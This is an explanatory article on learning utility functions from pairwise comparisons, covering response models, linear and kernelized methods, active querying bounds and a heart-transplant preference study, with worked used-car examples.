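# Learning utility functions from preference feedback: linear utilities, kernelized utilities and mixed-initiative queries

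## What does it mean to learn a utility function from preferences?

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Hardly anyone can state these numbers directly, but most people can say which of two options they prefer. Much work in economics, psychology and computer science tries to infer the function from such answers. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a statistical model for this in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the other standard model in 1952. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews applications to soft drinks, aircraft wiring and the ranking of scientific journals. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives kidney exchange, product recommendation and the training of large language models as further applications.

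Take someone looking for a used car on a website. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, imagined such a buyer, who prefers red to black if the car is a sports car. Suppose the site has four cars in stock:

| Car | Type | Colour | Price | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sports car | red | $30,000 | (1, 1, 30) |
| B | sports car | black | $30,000 | (1, 0, 30) |
| C | minivan | black | $24,000 | (0, 0, 24) |
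| D | minivan | red | $24,000 | (0, 1, 24) |

Each car is an option. The program that estimates the utility, called the learner, takes numbers as input. It therefore needs a feature map, written φ(x), which turns an option x into a list of numbers. The feature map in the table records whether the car is a sports car, whether it is red, and its price in thousands of dollars.

Say the buyer likes A best, then B, then C, then D. She prefers red among the sports cars and black among the minivans. Then U(A) = 4, U(B) = 3, U(C) = 2, U(D) = 1 is a utility function for her, because the car she prefers always has the higher number. A buyer who liked A more than B, B more than C and C more than A would have no utility function, and most of the theory sets aside people with unstable preferences. Domshlak and Joachims use a slightly weaker condition, requiring only that U never rank a car above one the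 buyer prefers to it. This allows for pairs on which she has no opinion.

A linear method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the given features, U(x) = w·φ(x). A kernelized method instead uses a weighted sum of similarities between options, so it can represent utility functions that a weighted sum of the original features cannot. A mixed-initiative method lets both the learner and the user choose what feedback comes next. For example, the learner may ask a buyer about A and B, and the buyer may volunteer that both cost too much.

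### Comparisons and rankings

A comparison is feedback that the buyer prefers one option to another, such as A ≻ B. A ranking puts several options in order. Any ranking of k options gives k(k−1)/2 comparisons, because the top option is preferred to k−1 others, the next to k−2, and so on. The buyer's ranking of four cars gives six comparisons, namely A ≻ B, A ≻ C, A ≻ D, B ≻ C, B ≻ D and C ≻ D.

These six comparisons provide less evidence than six independent ones would. Six separate yes-or-no questions could be answered in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to an order of four cars. Once the ranking has A above B and B above C, for example, A ≻ C follows. Errors are also correlated. If the buyer misreads the price of A, the mistake affects all three comparisons involving A.

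OpenAI ran into this when it trained InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human rankings. Its labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model (the network that serves as the utility function) overfit in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the comparisons from one ranking together and averaging over them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the averaging, a prompt with nine answers would outweigh a prompt with four just because it generates more pairs.

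### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The buyer's comparisons determine only the order of the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1, so 100, 3, 2, 1 would represent them equally well. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as cubing or taking the exponential, then gives an equally good utility function. Utility is cardinal when the differences are also meaningful, so that one can ask whether the step from B to A matters more to the buyer than the step from D to B. A cardinal utility U can be replaced only by aU + b with a > 0, the same kind of change as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

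If comparisons are noiseless, meaning the buyer never makes a mistake, they reveal only the order of the items, even if we ask about every pair on the site. We can learn more by assuming a form for U, because this rules out some of the transformations that preserve the order. For example, the cube of a weighted sum is not in general a weighted sum of the same features.

Choices involving gambles also reveal more about utility than plain comparisons do. Suppose the buyer can have B for certain or a gamble that gives her A with probability p and D otherwise. If she maximizes expected utility, she is indifferent when U(B) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(D). If her utilities for A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 2 and 1, she is indifferent at p = 2/3. If they are 100, 3, 2 and 1, she is indifferent at about p = 0.02, so her answers distinguish the two functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability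 in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) draws on the classical result that preferences over such gambles determine utility up to a change of the form aU + b.

Someone buying one car from a known list only needs the order of their preferences to find the best car. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise argues that a utility correct up to an increasing transformation is enough to pick a language model's best response. Cardinal utility becomes necessary when a single decision brings a gain in one place and a loss in another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe a developer choosing between two language models on three prompts. One model wins two prompts on spelling and style, gains worth 0.2 each, and the other wins the remaining prompt by correcting a dangerous medical error, a gain worth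 100. Ordinal data shows only that the first model wins two prompts and the second wins one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible preference.

### What a response model adds

Real people do slip, and oddly enough the slips help. A response model gives the probability that a person picks A over B as a function of the difference in their utilities:

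P(A ≻ B) = F(U(A) − U(B))

The usual story behind it is that on each occasion the buyer sees each car's utility plus some random noise, and picks whichever total is higher. F is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. It rises from 0 to 1, and F(0) = 1/2, so that equal utilities make the choice a coin toss. If F is the logistic function, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

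P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If F is the standard normal distribution function Φ, the result is the probit model, also called the Thurstone or Thurstone–Mosteller model:

P(A ≻ B) = Φ(U(A) − U(B))

Cattelan gives an example from a real survey, in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities two at a time and said which they would rather visit. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. With the utility of Stockholm set at 0, the fitted probit model gives London a utility of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the predicted probability that a student prefers London is Φ(0.982 − 0.561) = 0.66. This matches the raw answers if one splits the undecided students evenly.

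The Bradley–Terry model would need a gap of roughly 0.7, not 0.42, to produce the same 66 per cent. Both figures are equally correct, because a response model determines utility differences only relative to the noise. Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every probability unchanged. The model doesn't determine the zero point either, which is why Stockholm's utility could be set arbitrarily. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. For example, the car buyer may not want A even if they prefer it to everything else on the site.

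Within those limits, though, noisy answers reveal much more than noiseless ones. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the buyer wants more of every feature, and every question compares one car with another that is better on all of them. A buyer who never errs always picks the better car, whatever weights she puts on the features, so no number of answers reveals anything about the weights. A buyer who follows the Bradley–Terry model errs more often when the two cars are closer in utility, so the frequency of her errors reveals the size of the utility gap and therefore something about the weights. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern for sequences of actions, where logistic noise reveals cardinal information that noiseless comparisons do not. They stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough data to estimate the choice probability for every pair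 precisely.

How far should one trust that form? Whitfill and Slocum are sceptical. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are about equal, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns about equal utility gaps, which is absurd if the gap is supposed to measure importance. They also observe that most datasets contain each pair only once, which leaves no frequency to read. (This second complaint has less force when utility depends on features, since similar pairs can then stand in for repeats.)

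Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, taking 6 to 10 per cent longer per item than with plain comparisons. A model fitted to the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model fitted to the comparisons alone. But a model trained on these amounts should be better at predicting them, and no money changed hands. The result mostly shows that the amounts are more than noise, so the spelling example is the stronger argument.

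The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, which lets us make the earlier worry about dependent comparisons more precise. In this model, the buyer picks her favourite from k cars with probability proportional to e^U, then her favourite from those left, and so on. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two estimators for such data. One uses the probability of the entire ranking, and the other splits the ranking into pairs and treats them as independent. Both converge, but the splitting estimator has the larger variance in large samples. The loss may be modest, since *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) derives comparable error bounds for the two approaches when the rankings are complete. For partial rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016)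 warns that giving every available pair equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Anyone who needs independent comparisons under this model can fix in advance some pairs that share no car, such as A with B and C with D, but this keeps only two of the six comparisons from a ranking of four cars.

### Three goals that come apart

"Learning the utility" can mean at least three things, and a method can do well at one of them and badly at another.

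A learner may only have to predict new comparisons. Ge and colleagues measure its error as the probability that the estimated utility Û and the true utility U rank a randomly drawn pair differently. They score predictions against U rather than the buyer's answers, so the buyer's mistakes do not count against the learner.

Recovering the utility itself is harder. For a weighted sum, Ge and colleagues measure the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. In the example with one car better on every feature, a learner can predict every answer from a buyer who never makes a mistake without knowing her weights. *Recovering utility* (2023) explains that a utility function immediately implies a preference order, but that going from preferences to a utility function is more delicate. It adds that even a theory in which each preference has a unique utility does not guarantee that finite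 choice data will lead to it.

Often, though, the buyer just wants a good car. The measure for that is regret, the utility lost by offering the learner's choice x̂ instead of the best available option x*:

regret = U(x*) − U(x̂)

Suppose the learner's estimate ranks the cars A, D, C, B. It gets three of the six comparisons wrong, but its regret is zero because it still offers A. If the estimate is instead B, A, C, D, only one comparison is wrong, but the learner offers B. Its regret is 1 if the true utilities of A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 97 if they are 100, 3, 2 and 1. Whether regret is zero depends only on the order of the utilities, but the size of the regret is meaningful only if utility is cardinal.

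Zhu and colleagues prove that accurate estimates can still lead to bad choices. In their setting, the standard estimate of the weights converges as comparisons accumulate, provided one measures the error mainly in the directions that the comparisons cover. Yet in some cases the option with the highest estimated utility has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has. This happens because one option hardly ever appears in the data. If the buyer has compared minivans hundreds of times and a convertible only once, and the convertible won, its estimated utility may be far too high, and a learner that offers the top-scoring car will offer the convertible. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by lowering each option's score in proportion to how poorly the comparisons cover it.

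## How is a linear utility learned from comparisons, and how many does it need?

A linear method assumes that U(x) = w·φ(x), so learning the utility means finding the weights w. If the buyer prefers car A to car B, then w·φ(A) is greater than w·φ(B), or equivalently

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

The difference vector of a comparison is φ(A) − φ(B). Its entry for a feature is zero when both cars have the same value for that feature, so we learn nothing directly about how much the buyer cares about price by comparing two cars at the same price.

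Learning the weights is therefore a classification problem. For a given w, the difference vectors z with w·z = 0 form a flat surface through the origin, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. The buyer prefers the first car for pairs on one side of the surface and the second car for pairs on the other. Given some difference vectors labeled with her answers, the learner looks for a w whose surface separates the two groups. Doubling every weight doesn't move the surface, so error-free answers can determine only the direction of w. The learner has to set the scale, for example by making the weights add up to 1.

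### Three comparisons between cars

This section uses a new buyer, because the previous buyer's taste in colour depends on the type of car, which no weighted sum of those features can represent. The new buyer cares only about boot space and fuel economy, each scored from 0 to 10, and wants more of both. Her weights are w = (t, 1 − t), where t is the weight on boot space. Before she compares any cars, t could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

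| Question | Cars (boot space, fuel economy) | She prefers | Preferred minus rejected | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 4) or (4, 8) | (8, 4) | (4, −4) | t > 0.5 |
| 2 | (6, 4) or (5, 7) | (5, 7) | (−1, 3) | t < 0.75 |
| 3 | (8, 2) or (5, 7) | (8, 2) | (3, −5) | t > 0.625 |

Her answer to question 1 means that 4t − 4(1 − t) > 0, so t > 0.5. After three answers, t must lie between 0.625 and 0.75, an eighth of the original range. Each answer halves the range because each question compares two cars that would tie if t were at the midpoint of the remaining range.

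### The maximum-margin method

Any t between 0.625 and 0.75 fits all three answers. The maximum-margin method picks the w whose surface is as far as possible from the nearest difference vector, so that small changes in the data are least likely to flip an answer. Thorsten Joachims published this method in 2002 as the ranking support vector machine, or ranking SVM, and used it to improve search engines, taking the comparisons from users' clicks.

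The learner orients each difference vector as preferred minus rejected, and then finds the shortest w for which w·z ≥ 1 for every one of them. The distance from the surface to the nearest vector is at least 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. For the car buyer the solution is w = (2, 1), or (0.67, 0.33) after rescaling. Questions 2 and 3 both give w·z = 1 exactly. Question 1 gives 4, and deleting it would not change the result. The solution is also a weighted sum of the difference vectors that touch the margin:

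(2, 1) = 3.25 × (−1, 3) + 1.75 × (3, −5)

Real answers often contradict each other, and then no w satisfies every constraint. The usual version gives each comparison i an allowance ξᵢ ≥ 0 and charges for it:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

A large C makes the learner fit the answers closely, and a small C allows more violations to get a wide margin.

### Maximum likelihood under the logistic model

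The ranking SVM has no response model, so it treats a violated comparison as a cost without asking how probable the mistake was. Maximum likelihood starts from the response model instead, and chooses the weights that make the buyer's actual answers most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with difference vector z has probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·z)), so the learner minimizes

Σ log(1 + e^(−w·zᵢ))

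This function is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Each step adds a multiple of every comparison's difference vector to w. The multiple is proportional to the probability that the current weights give to the opposite answer, so it is largest for the most surprising answers.

No w is best for the three car comparisons. The weights (2, 1) agree with every answer, but (20, 10) make the same answers more probable, and (200, 100) make them more probable still. This happens whenever some w agrees with every answer, so practitioners penalize large weights or fix the scale.

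If the weights must add up to 1, the most likely t is about 0.80, which lies outside the range that the answers allow. At t = 0.80, the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.92, 0.45 and 0.80. At the maximum-margin solution, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.58 and 0.58, and their product is smaller. Maximum likelihood fits the first and third answers better by treating the second as a probable slip, which is reasonable only if the buyer really is this error-prone.

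### Cutting planes

Both methods return a single w. A cutting-plane method instead keeps the set of weights that are still possible, as in the table for t. With more features, this set is a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts off the weights inconsistent with it. The learner tries to ask questions that cut through the middle of the set.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed the best-known version, the polyhedral method, for market research in 2003 and 2004. It computes the polyhedron's analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of its distances to the faces. It then fits an ellipsoid around the polyhedron and takes the longest axis, along which the weights are most uncertain. The two ends of that axis represent hypothetical customers with very different weights. For each, the method designs the product that this customer would like best, subject to a cap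 on how much a customer at the centre would like it. The real customer's choice between the two products removes roughly half of the polyhedron.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, note that this method works well in practice but has no guarantee of convergence, because successive cuts can be nearly parallel. A long, thin polyhedron can then keep shrinking in one direction but hardly at all in the others. Their alternative finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and makes d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through its centre, where d is the number of features. It chooses the cuts first and then solves for pairs of products that produce them. Each round of d − 1 questions multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

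For six features, that factor is 0.89 per five questions, which is slow. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.05 after 165 questions. In simulation, the method does much better than its guarantee. Wei and colleagues simulated 100 customers for a wireless headset with four features and asked each up to 30 questions. After about 10 questions, every weight vector left in the polyhedron had the right signs, while the theory guaranteed this only after 39. The new method also beat the older polyhedral method on most measures, though the customers were nearly identical, with price weights all close to −0.7.

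All of this assumes the customer never makes a mistake. Suppose the car buyer answers question 1 incorrectly, and the learner concludes that t < 0.5 when t is actually 0.7. Every later question will concern values below 0.5, so her correct answers will move the estimate up toward 0.5 but never past it. Wei and colleagues leave response errors to future work.

### Why choosing the comparisons matters

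A passive learner receives comparisons between pairs it did not choose, such as a log of past purchases, while an active learner chooses the pairs. Ge and colleagues study what can be guaranteed in each setting, for predicting comparisons and for recovering the weights.

Prediction from passive data is an ordinary classification problem, and it is easy when the answers contain no errors. By a classical result, the learner then needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons to predict all but a fraction ε of new pairs correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ.

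Ge and colleagues prove that, when answers are noisy, no learner can efficiently guarantee good predictions for every source of pairs. Their proof uses a source that only supplies a nearly tied pair, so each answer is almost a coin toss and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. The result holds for both the Bradley–Terry and probit models. It is less alarming than it sounds because the error measure counts a wrong prediction about two nearly identical cars as a full mistake, even though a buyer who ends up with the slightly worse one loses almost nothing.

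Efficient prediction is possible again if near-ties are rare and the pairs are spread out, with no region too crowded or too empty and few extreme values. The condition on near-ties, known as Tsybakov noise, limits how often the chance of a wrong answer comes close to one half. Ge and colleagues show that both standard response models satisfy it when the pairs are spread out in this way.

Recovering the weights from passive data can be impossible even without noise. If one car in every question is better on every feature, as in the previous section's example, a buyer who cares only about boot space and a buyer who cares only about fuel economy give identical answers. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 away from one of them, and more data of the same kind won't help.

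Prediction accuracy doesn't drop, because the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones. If two weight vectors rank every pair from that source the same way, mistaking one for the other doesn't change any prediction.

Logistic noise can help the passive learner, because the frequency of errors reveals the size of the utility gaps. Zhu and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood error after n comparisons is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), measured in the directions that the difference vectors cover. Bounding the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over the data, to stay above some positive number. This eigenvalue measures how much the difference vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. If the two cars in every pair had the same fuel economy, the eigenvalue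 would be zero, and the bound would not limit the error in the fuel-economy weight. Ge and colleagues extend the bound to other response models in which the logarithm of F is sufficiently curved.

An active learner can choose comparisons that give good coverage. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues runs a binary search along each of the d − 1 free directions in turn, as the three car questions did for t. It constructs a pair whose difference vector cuts the remaining set of weights in half, keeps the half consistent with the answer, and repeats until the set fits in a small enough box. If the answers contain no errors, getting within ε of the true weights takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions. Halving the permitted error adds about one question per direction, whereas in the passive bound for prediction it doubles the number of comparisons.

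To handle noisy answers, the algorithm repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. If the vote is too close, it concludes that the true weights lie near the cut and moves on to the next direction. The number of questions is still polynomial under logistic noise, but it can be very large. With six features, utilities between 0 and 1, standard logistic noise and ε = 0.05, the formula gives more than 128,000 repetitions per question. The noise is severe on this scale, since even when the gap in utility is as large as possible, the answer is right only 73 per cent of the time. A real person would also remember her previous answer, so the repetitions wouldn't be independent.

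Under logistic noise, the active and passive bounds both grow as 1/ε² if ε is the distance between the true and estimated weights, so Ge and colleagues seem too generous in describing their active bound as much better. The active learner does gain a guarantee that its questions cover every direction. The saving from 1/ε to log(1/ε) comparisons applies when the answers contain no errors.

### The fewest questions that could suffice

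In the car example, three either-or answers can form only eight patterns, so they can distinguish at most eight ranges of t. However the questions are chosen, at least one of these ranges must be at least an eighth as long as the original range.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to d features. The proof uses the largest possible set of weight vectors in which every two are more than 2ε apart. Weights that add up to 1 have d − 1 free directions, so the set contains at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors, for some constant c. Each question has three possible answers (A, B or a tie), so Q questions have at most 3^Q patterns of answers. If there are fewer patterns than vectors, two vectors share a pattern, and the learner returns the same estimate for both. That estimate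 cannot be within ε of each, because they are more than 2ε apart. So 3^Q must be at least c(1/ε)^(d−1), which makes Q at least of order d log(1/ε). For six features and ε = 0.05, the inequality for 3^Q gives about 14 questions if we ignore c.

| Method | Questions that suffice if all answers are correct |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | order d log(1/ε) |
| Binary search, Ge and colleagues | order d log(√d/ε) |
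| Perpendicular cuts, Wei and colleagues | order d² log(1/ε) |
| Sieving, Zilberstein and colleagues | order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), on average |
| Cuts through the analytic centre | no guarantee in advance |

Sieving learns a person's weights by finding her favourite among all options whose feature vectors have length 1, since that favourite points in the same direction as her weights. The algorithm covers this set of options with a fine grid of candidates. In each round, the person sorts a random sample of the candidates by pairwise comparisons, and the algorithm uses the resulting order to rule out others she has never seen. On average, a round removes at least half of the remaining candidates.

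Zilberstein and colleagues combine sieving with cutting planes. Their hybrid first asks up to 30 questions that cut the set through its analytic centre, which shrinks it quickly, and then switches to sieving, which provides the guarantee. They tested it on simulated people with random weights on six features, with a limit of 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target accuracy. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the tighter targets, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than either, and about as many as binary search.

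When the simulated people made errors on close comparisons, binary search lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid's error was 30 per cent smaller. Binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer, whereas the hybrid leaves some slack around each cut. But under the heaviest simulated noise, the paper reports only that the hybrid's error stayed below 0.35, against a target of 0.05, so its robustness is relative to binary search.

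### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues then tested the hybrid with real people. Earlier studies of organ allocation asked which of two patients should receive an organ, but they asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, described by six features. In one question, the second system kept 67.4 per cent of untransplanted patients alive for a year, against 53.5 per cent for the first, but gave transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either system or answer that it was too close to call.

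The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). The study excluded another 22 who gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. Forty such questions is evidently a lot to ask, and the people who finished may be those who found the trade-offs easiest. Most came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so their weights are not evidence of what patients or the public want.

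Each person also answered ten random questions that the learner had not used. The fitted utility predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent without the "too close to call" responses. The paper also reports 93.6 per cent, but only by counting a wrong prediction as correct if the estimated gap in utility was at most 0.1, so the first two figures better measure how well the method predicts people's choices.

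To test whether the remaining errors came from assuming linearity, the team gave three language models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 people who had explained some of their choices. A language model could in principle pick up thresholds or absolute priorities that a weighted sum misses. The best of them predicted 79.2 per cent of the 130 test answers, and the linear utility predicted 82.3 per cent. The difference is four answers, far too few to show that linear utilities are better. But the result suggests that any non-linear structure in these preferences was hard to find from about 40 comparisons and some comments.

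### What linearity buys

A linear utility has d − 1 free parameters however many options there are, so 40 questions can be enough to rank millions of options. By contrast, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that under the much weaker assumption that utilities increase with each feature, finding the option with the highest total utility for just two people can take a number of questions exponential in d.

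The weights are also easy to read. In the heart study, the average respondent put 0.37 on years of life gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting, 0.12 on the overall transplant rate, 0.10 on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 on transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 on the distance the heart travels. But the weights depend on how the features are scaled. The study mapped distances from 0 to 1,000 miles onto a scale from 0 to 1. If it had mapped 0 to 2,000 miles onto that scale, the same preferences would have given distance about twice the weight relative to the other features.

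Finding the best option also takes little computation. For a list of cars, the learner multiplies each car's features by the weights, adds the products and picks the car with the highest total. For larger problems, a linear utility can serve directly as the objective of a standard optimization program. People's utilities are easy to combine, because the average of several linear utilities is a linear utility with the average weights.

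Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged weights in this way to train a policy for allocating hearts, and tested it in a simulation based on patient records from April to December 2019. Measured by the respondents' utility, the policy achieved 95 per cent of what was possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US rules. But a policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92 per cent. Most of the improvement over the current rules therefore didn't require asking anyone about the other five features.

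## How does a kernel make the same method learn a non-linear utility?

The buyer in the first section prefers red to black in sports cars and black to red in minivans, a taste that no weighted sum of the given features can represent. Sports cars A and B differ only in colour, so A ≻ B requires a positive weight on red. Minivans C and D also differ only in colour, so C ≻ D requires a negative weight on red. Adding a separate feature for black doesn't help, because the weight on red would then have to be both higher and lower than the weight on black. The buyer's answers are not mistaken, and asking her more questions won't solve the problem.

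The learner lacks features for combinations, such as "red sports car". A kernel supplies them without anyone having to write them down. The learner still looks for the maximum-margin weights, as the ranking SVM does, but uses a different calculation.

### The kernel trick for comparisons

In the previous section's example, the maximum-margin weights were a weighted sum of difference vectors. This is true in general. Let xᵢ be the option the buyer preferred in comparison i, and xᵢ′ the one she rejected. Then

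w = Σ αᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ′)), with every αᵢ ≥ 0

If w had a part perpendicular to all the difference vectors, that part would make w longer without changing w·z for any comparison. The method picks the shortest w that fits the comparisons, so w has no such part. Comparisons that don't touch the margin get αᵢ = 0.

Putting this w into U(x) = w·φ(x) gives

U(x) = Σ αᵢ [φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) − φ(xᵢ′)·φ(x)]

The features now appear only in inner products between two options. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that returns such an inner product directly, so the learner can write

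U(x) = Σ αᵢ [K(xᵢ, x) − K(xᵢ′, x)]

A car gets a high utility if it is similar to cars the buyer chose, and a low one if it is similar to cars she rejected.

The learner still has to find the αᵢ. It does this by solving the dual problem, a restatement of the maximum-margin problem with one unknown per comparison instead of one per feature:

maximize Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ Gᵢⱼ, subject to αᵢ ≥ 0

Gᵢⱼ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − K(xᵢ, xⱼ′) − K(xᵢ′, xⱼ) + K(xᵢ′, xⱼ′)

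Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of difference vectors i and j, expanded into four terms. If the buyer's answers contradict each other, the version that allows for errors adds only the condition αᵢ ≤ C, which limits any one comparison's influence on the result. The learner never needs φ(x) itself, so the list of features can be enormous as long as K is quick to compute.

In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer used the trick to learn utilities from pairs. They tested it on points in a square with the utility 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). More of x₂ is better when x₁ is above 0.5 and worse when it is below, so this is a numerical version of the buyer's taste in colour. Their kernel, (x·x′ + 1)², has x₁x₂ among its hidden features and can represent this utility exactly. With 5 to 45 training points sorted into five ranks, the method ordered new pairs correctly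 more often than a classifier that treated the ranks as unrelated categories, and about as often as a regression on the rank numbers. All three methods used the same kernel, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the kernel improves on a linear utility.

### Red and black, worked through

Describe each car by four indicators, which record whether it is a sports car, a minivan, red and black. (Price can be left out, because it is the same within each pair.)

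| Car | Sports car | Minivan | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let s be the inner product of two cars' indicator vectors. It counts the attribute values they share: 2 for a car and itself, 1 for two red cars of different types, and 0 for a red sports car and a black minivan. Take the kernel K = s + s², which turns these counts into 6, 2 and 0:

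| K | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The buyer has made two comparisons, A ≻ B and C ≻ D. The entry of G for the first comparison with itself is 6 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 8, and the second comparison gives the same. The entry for the first with the second is K(A, C) − K(A, D) − K(B, C) + K(B, D) = 0 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −4. So

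G = [[8, −4], [−4, 8]]

The dual objective is α₁ + α₂ − 4α₁² + 4α₁α₂ − 4α₂², and it is largest at α₁ = α₂ = 1/4. The utility of A is then

U(A) = ¼(6 − 2) + ¼(0 − 2) = ½

The same sum gives U(B) = −½, U(C) = ½ and U(D) = −½. Each preferred car's utility is higher than that of the car it was compared with by exactly 1, the required margin.

With the linear kernel K = s, the matrix is [[2, −2], [−2, 2]] because the two difference vectors are opposites. The dual objective becomes α₁ + α₂ − (α₁ − α₂)². It grows without limit when α₁ and α₂ increase together, so no weights satisfy both comparisons.

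The s² term lets the method learn a non-linear utility because multiplying it out gives a product for every pair of indicators. The product of "sports car" and "red", for example, is 1 only for a red sports car. For any two of these cars, K is twice the number of descriptions that fit both, counting single values such as "red" and pairs such as "red sports car". Three descriptions fit A ("sports car", "red" and "red sports car"), so K(A, A) = 6. In the solution, the single values have zero weight, "red sports car" and "black minivan" each contribute +½, and "black sports car" and "red minivan" each contribute −½.

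The buyer likes A more than C, but this utility ranks them equally because neither of her two answers compared a sports car with a minivan. If she adds B ≻ C, the solution is α = 5/12 for each of the first two comparisons and 1/3 for the new one, and the utilities of A, B, C and D become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. These are the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the first section, each minus 2.5. The equal spacing comes from the margin, which requires a gap of 1 in every comparison, so it is not evidence that the buyer's preferences are equally strong.

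### A space in which every preference order is linear

*Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2005) extended this idea to combinations of any length. Earlier methods could handle interactions between attributes only if someone specified which attributes interacted. Domshlak and Joachims objected that a catalogue's attributes need not match a buyer's criteria. A buyer may like sports cars and like green, but strongly dislike green sports cars.

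They describe each option by n yes-or-no attributes, which give 2n values, counting each attribute and its negation. The feature map has one feature for every subset of these values, 4ⁿ in all. A feature equals 1 if the option has every value in the subset, and 0 otherwise. Features for subsets that contain both an attribute and its negation are always 0, and the empty subset isn't used. This leaves 3ⁿ − 1 useful features, because a subset can include each attribute, its negation or neither. The buyer's two attributes, type and colour, give eight useful features, four for single values and four for pairs.

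Their first theorem states that every preference order over the options is linear in this space. The proof uses the fact that a complete description, one that mentions all n attributes, fits exactly one option. Given any utility function for the order, we can set the weight of each complete description to the utility of its option and all other weights to zero. The weighted sum for an option is then its utility. For the four cars, the weights would be 4 on "red sports car", 3 on "black sports car", 2 on "black minivan" and 1 on "red minivan". Two cars with the same attribute values get the same utility, so the theorem doesn't cover preferences that depend on something the catalogue doesn't record.

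With 20 attributes, 4ⁿ is about 1.1 trillion, far too many weights to store. The kernel avoids this:

K(x, x′) = λ₁s + λ₂s² + … + λₙsⁿ

Here s is again the number of values the two options share, and the λs are non-negative numbers the designer picks. The powers of s generate all products of up to n indicators. Computing K takes time proportional to n, and solving the dual takes time polynomial in the number of comparisons. Domshlak and Joachims reported that their program could handle about 10,000 attributes and 10,000 statements.

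The kernel does not treat all descriptions alike. It multiplies the feature for a description of k values by √c(k), where c(k) depends on the λs:

c(k) = Σ λₗ × (the number of ways to sort l distinct objects into k labelled boxes with none empty), summed over l from k to n

To contribute u to the utility, a description needs a weight of u/√c(k), which adds u²/c(k) to the squared length of w. Since the method picks the shortest w, it favours descriptions with a large c(k).

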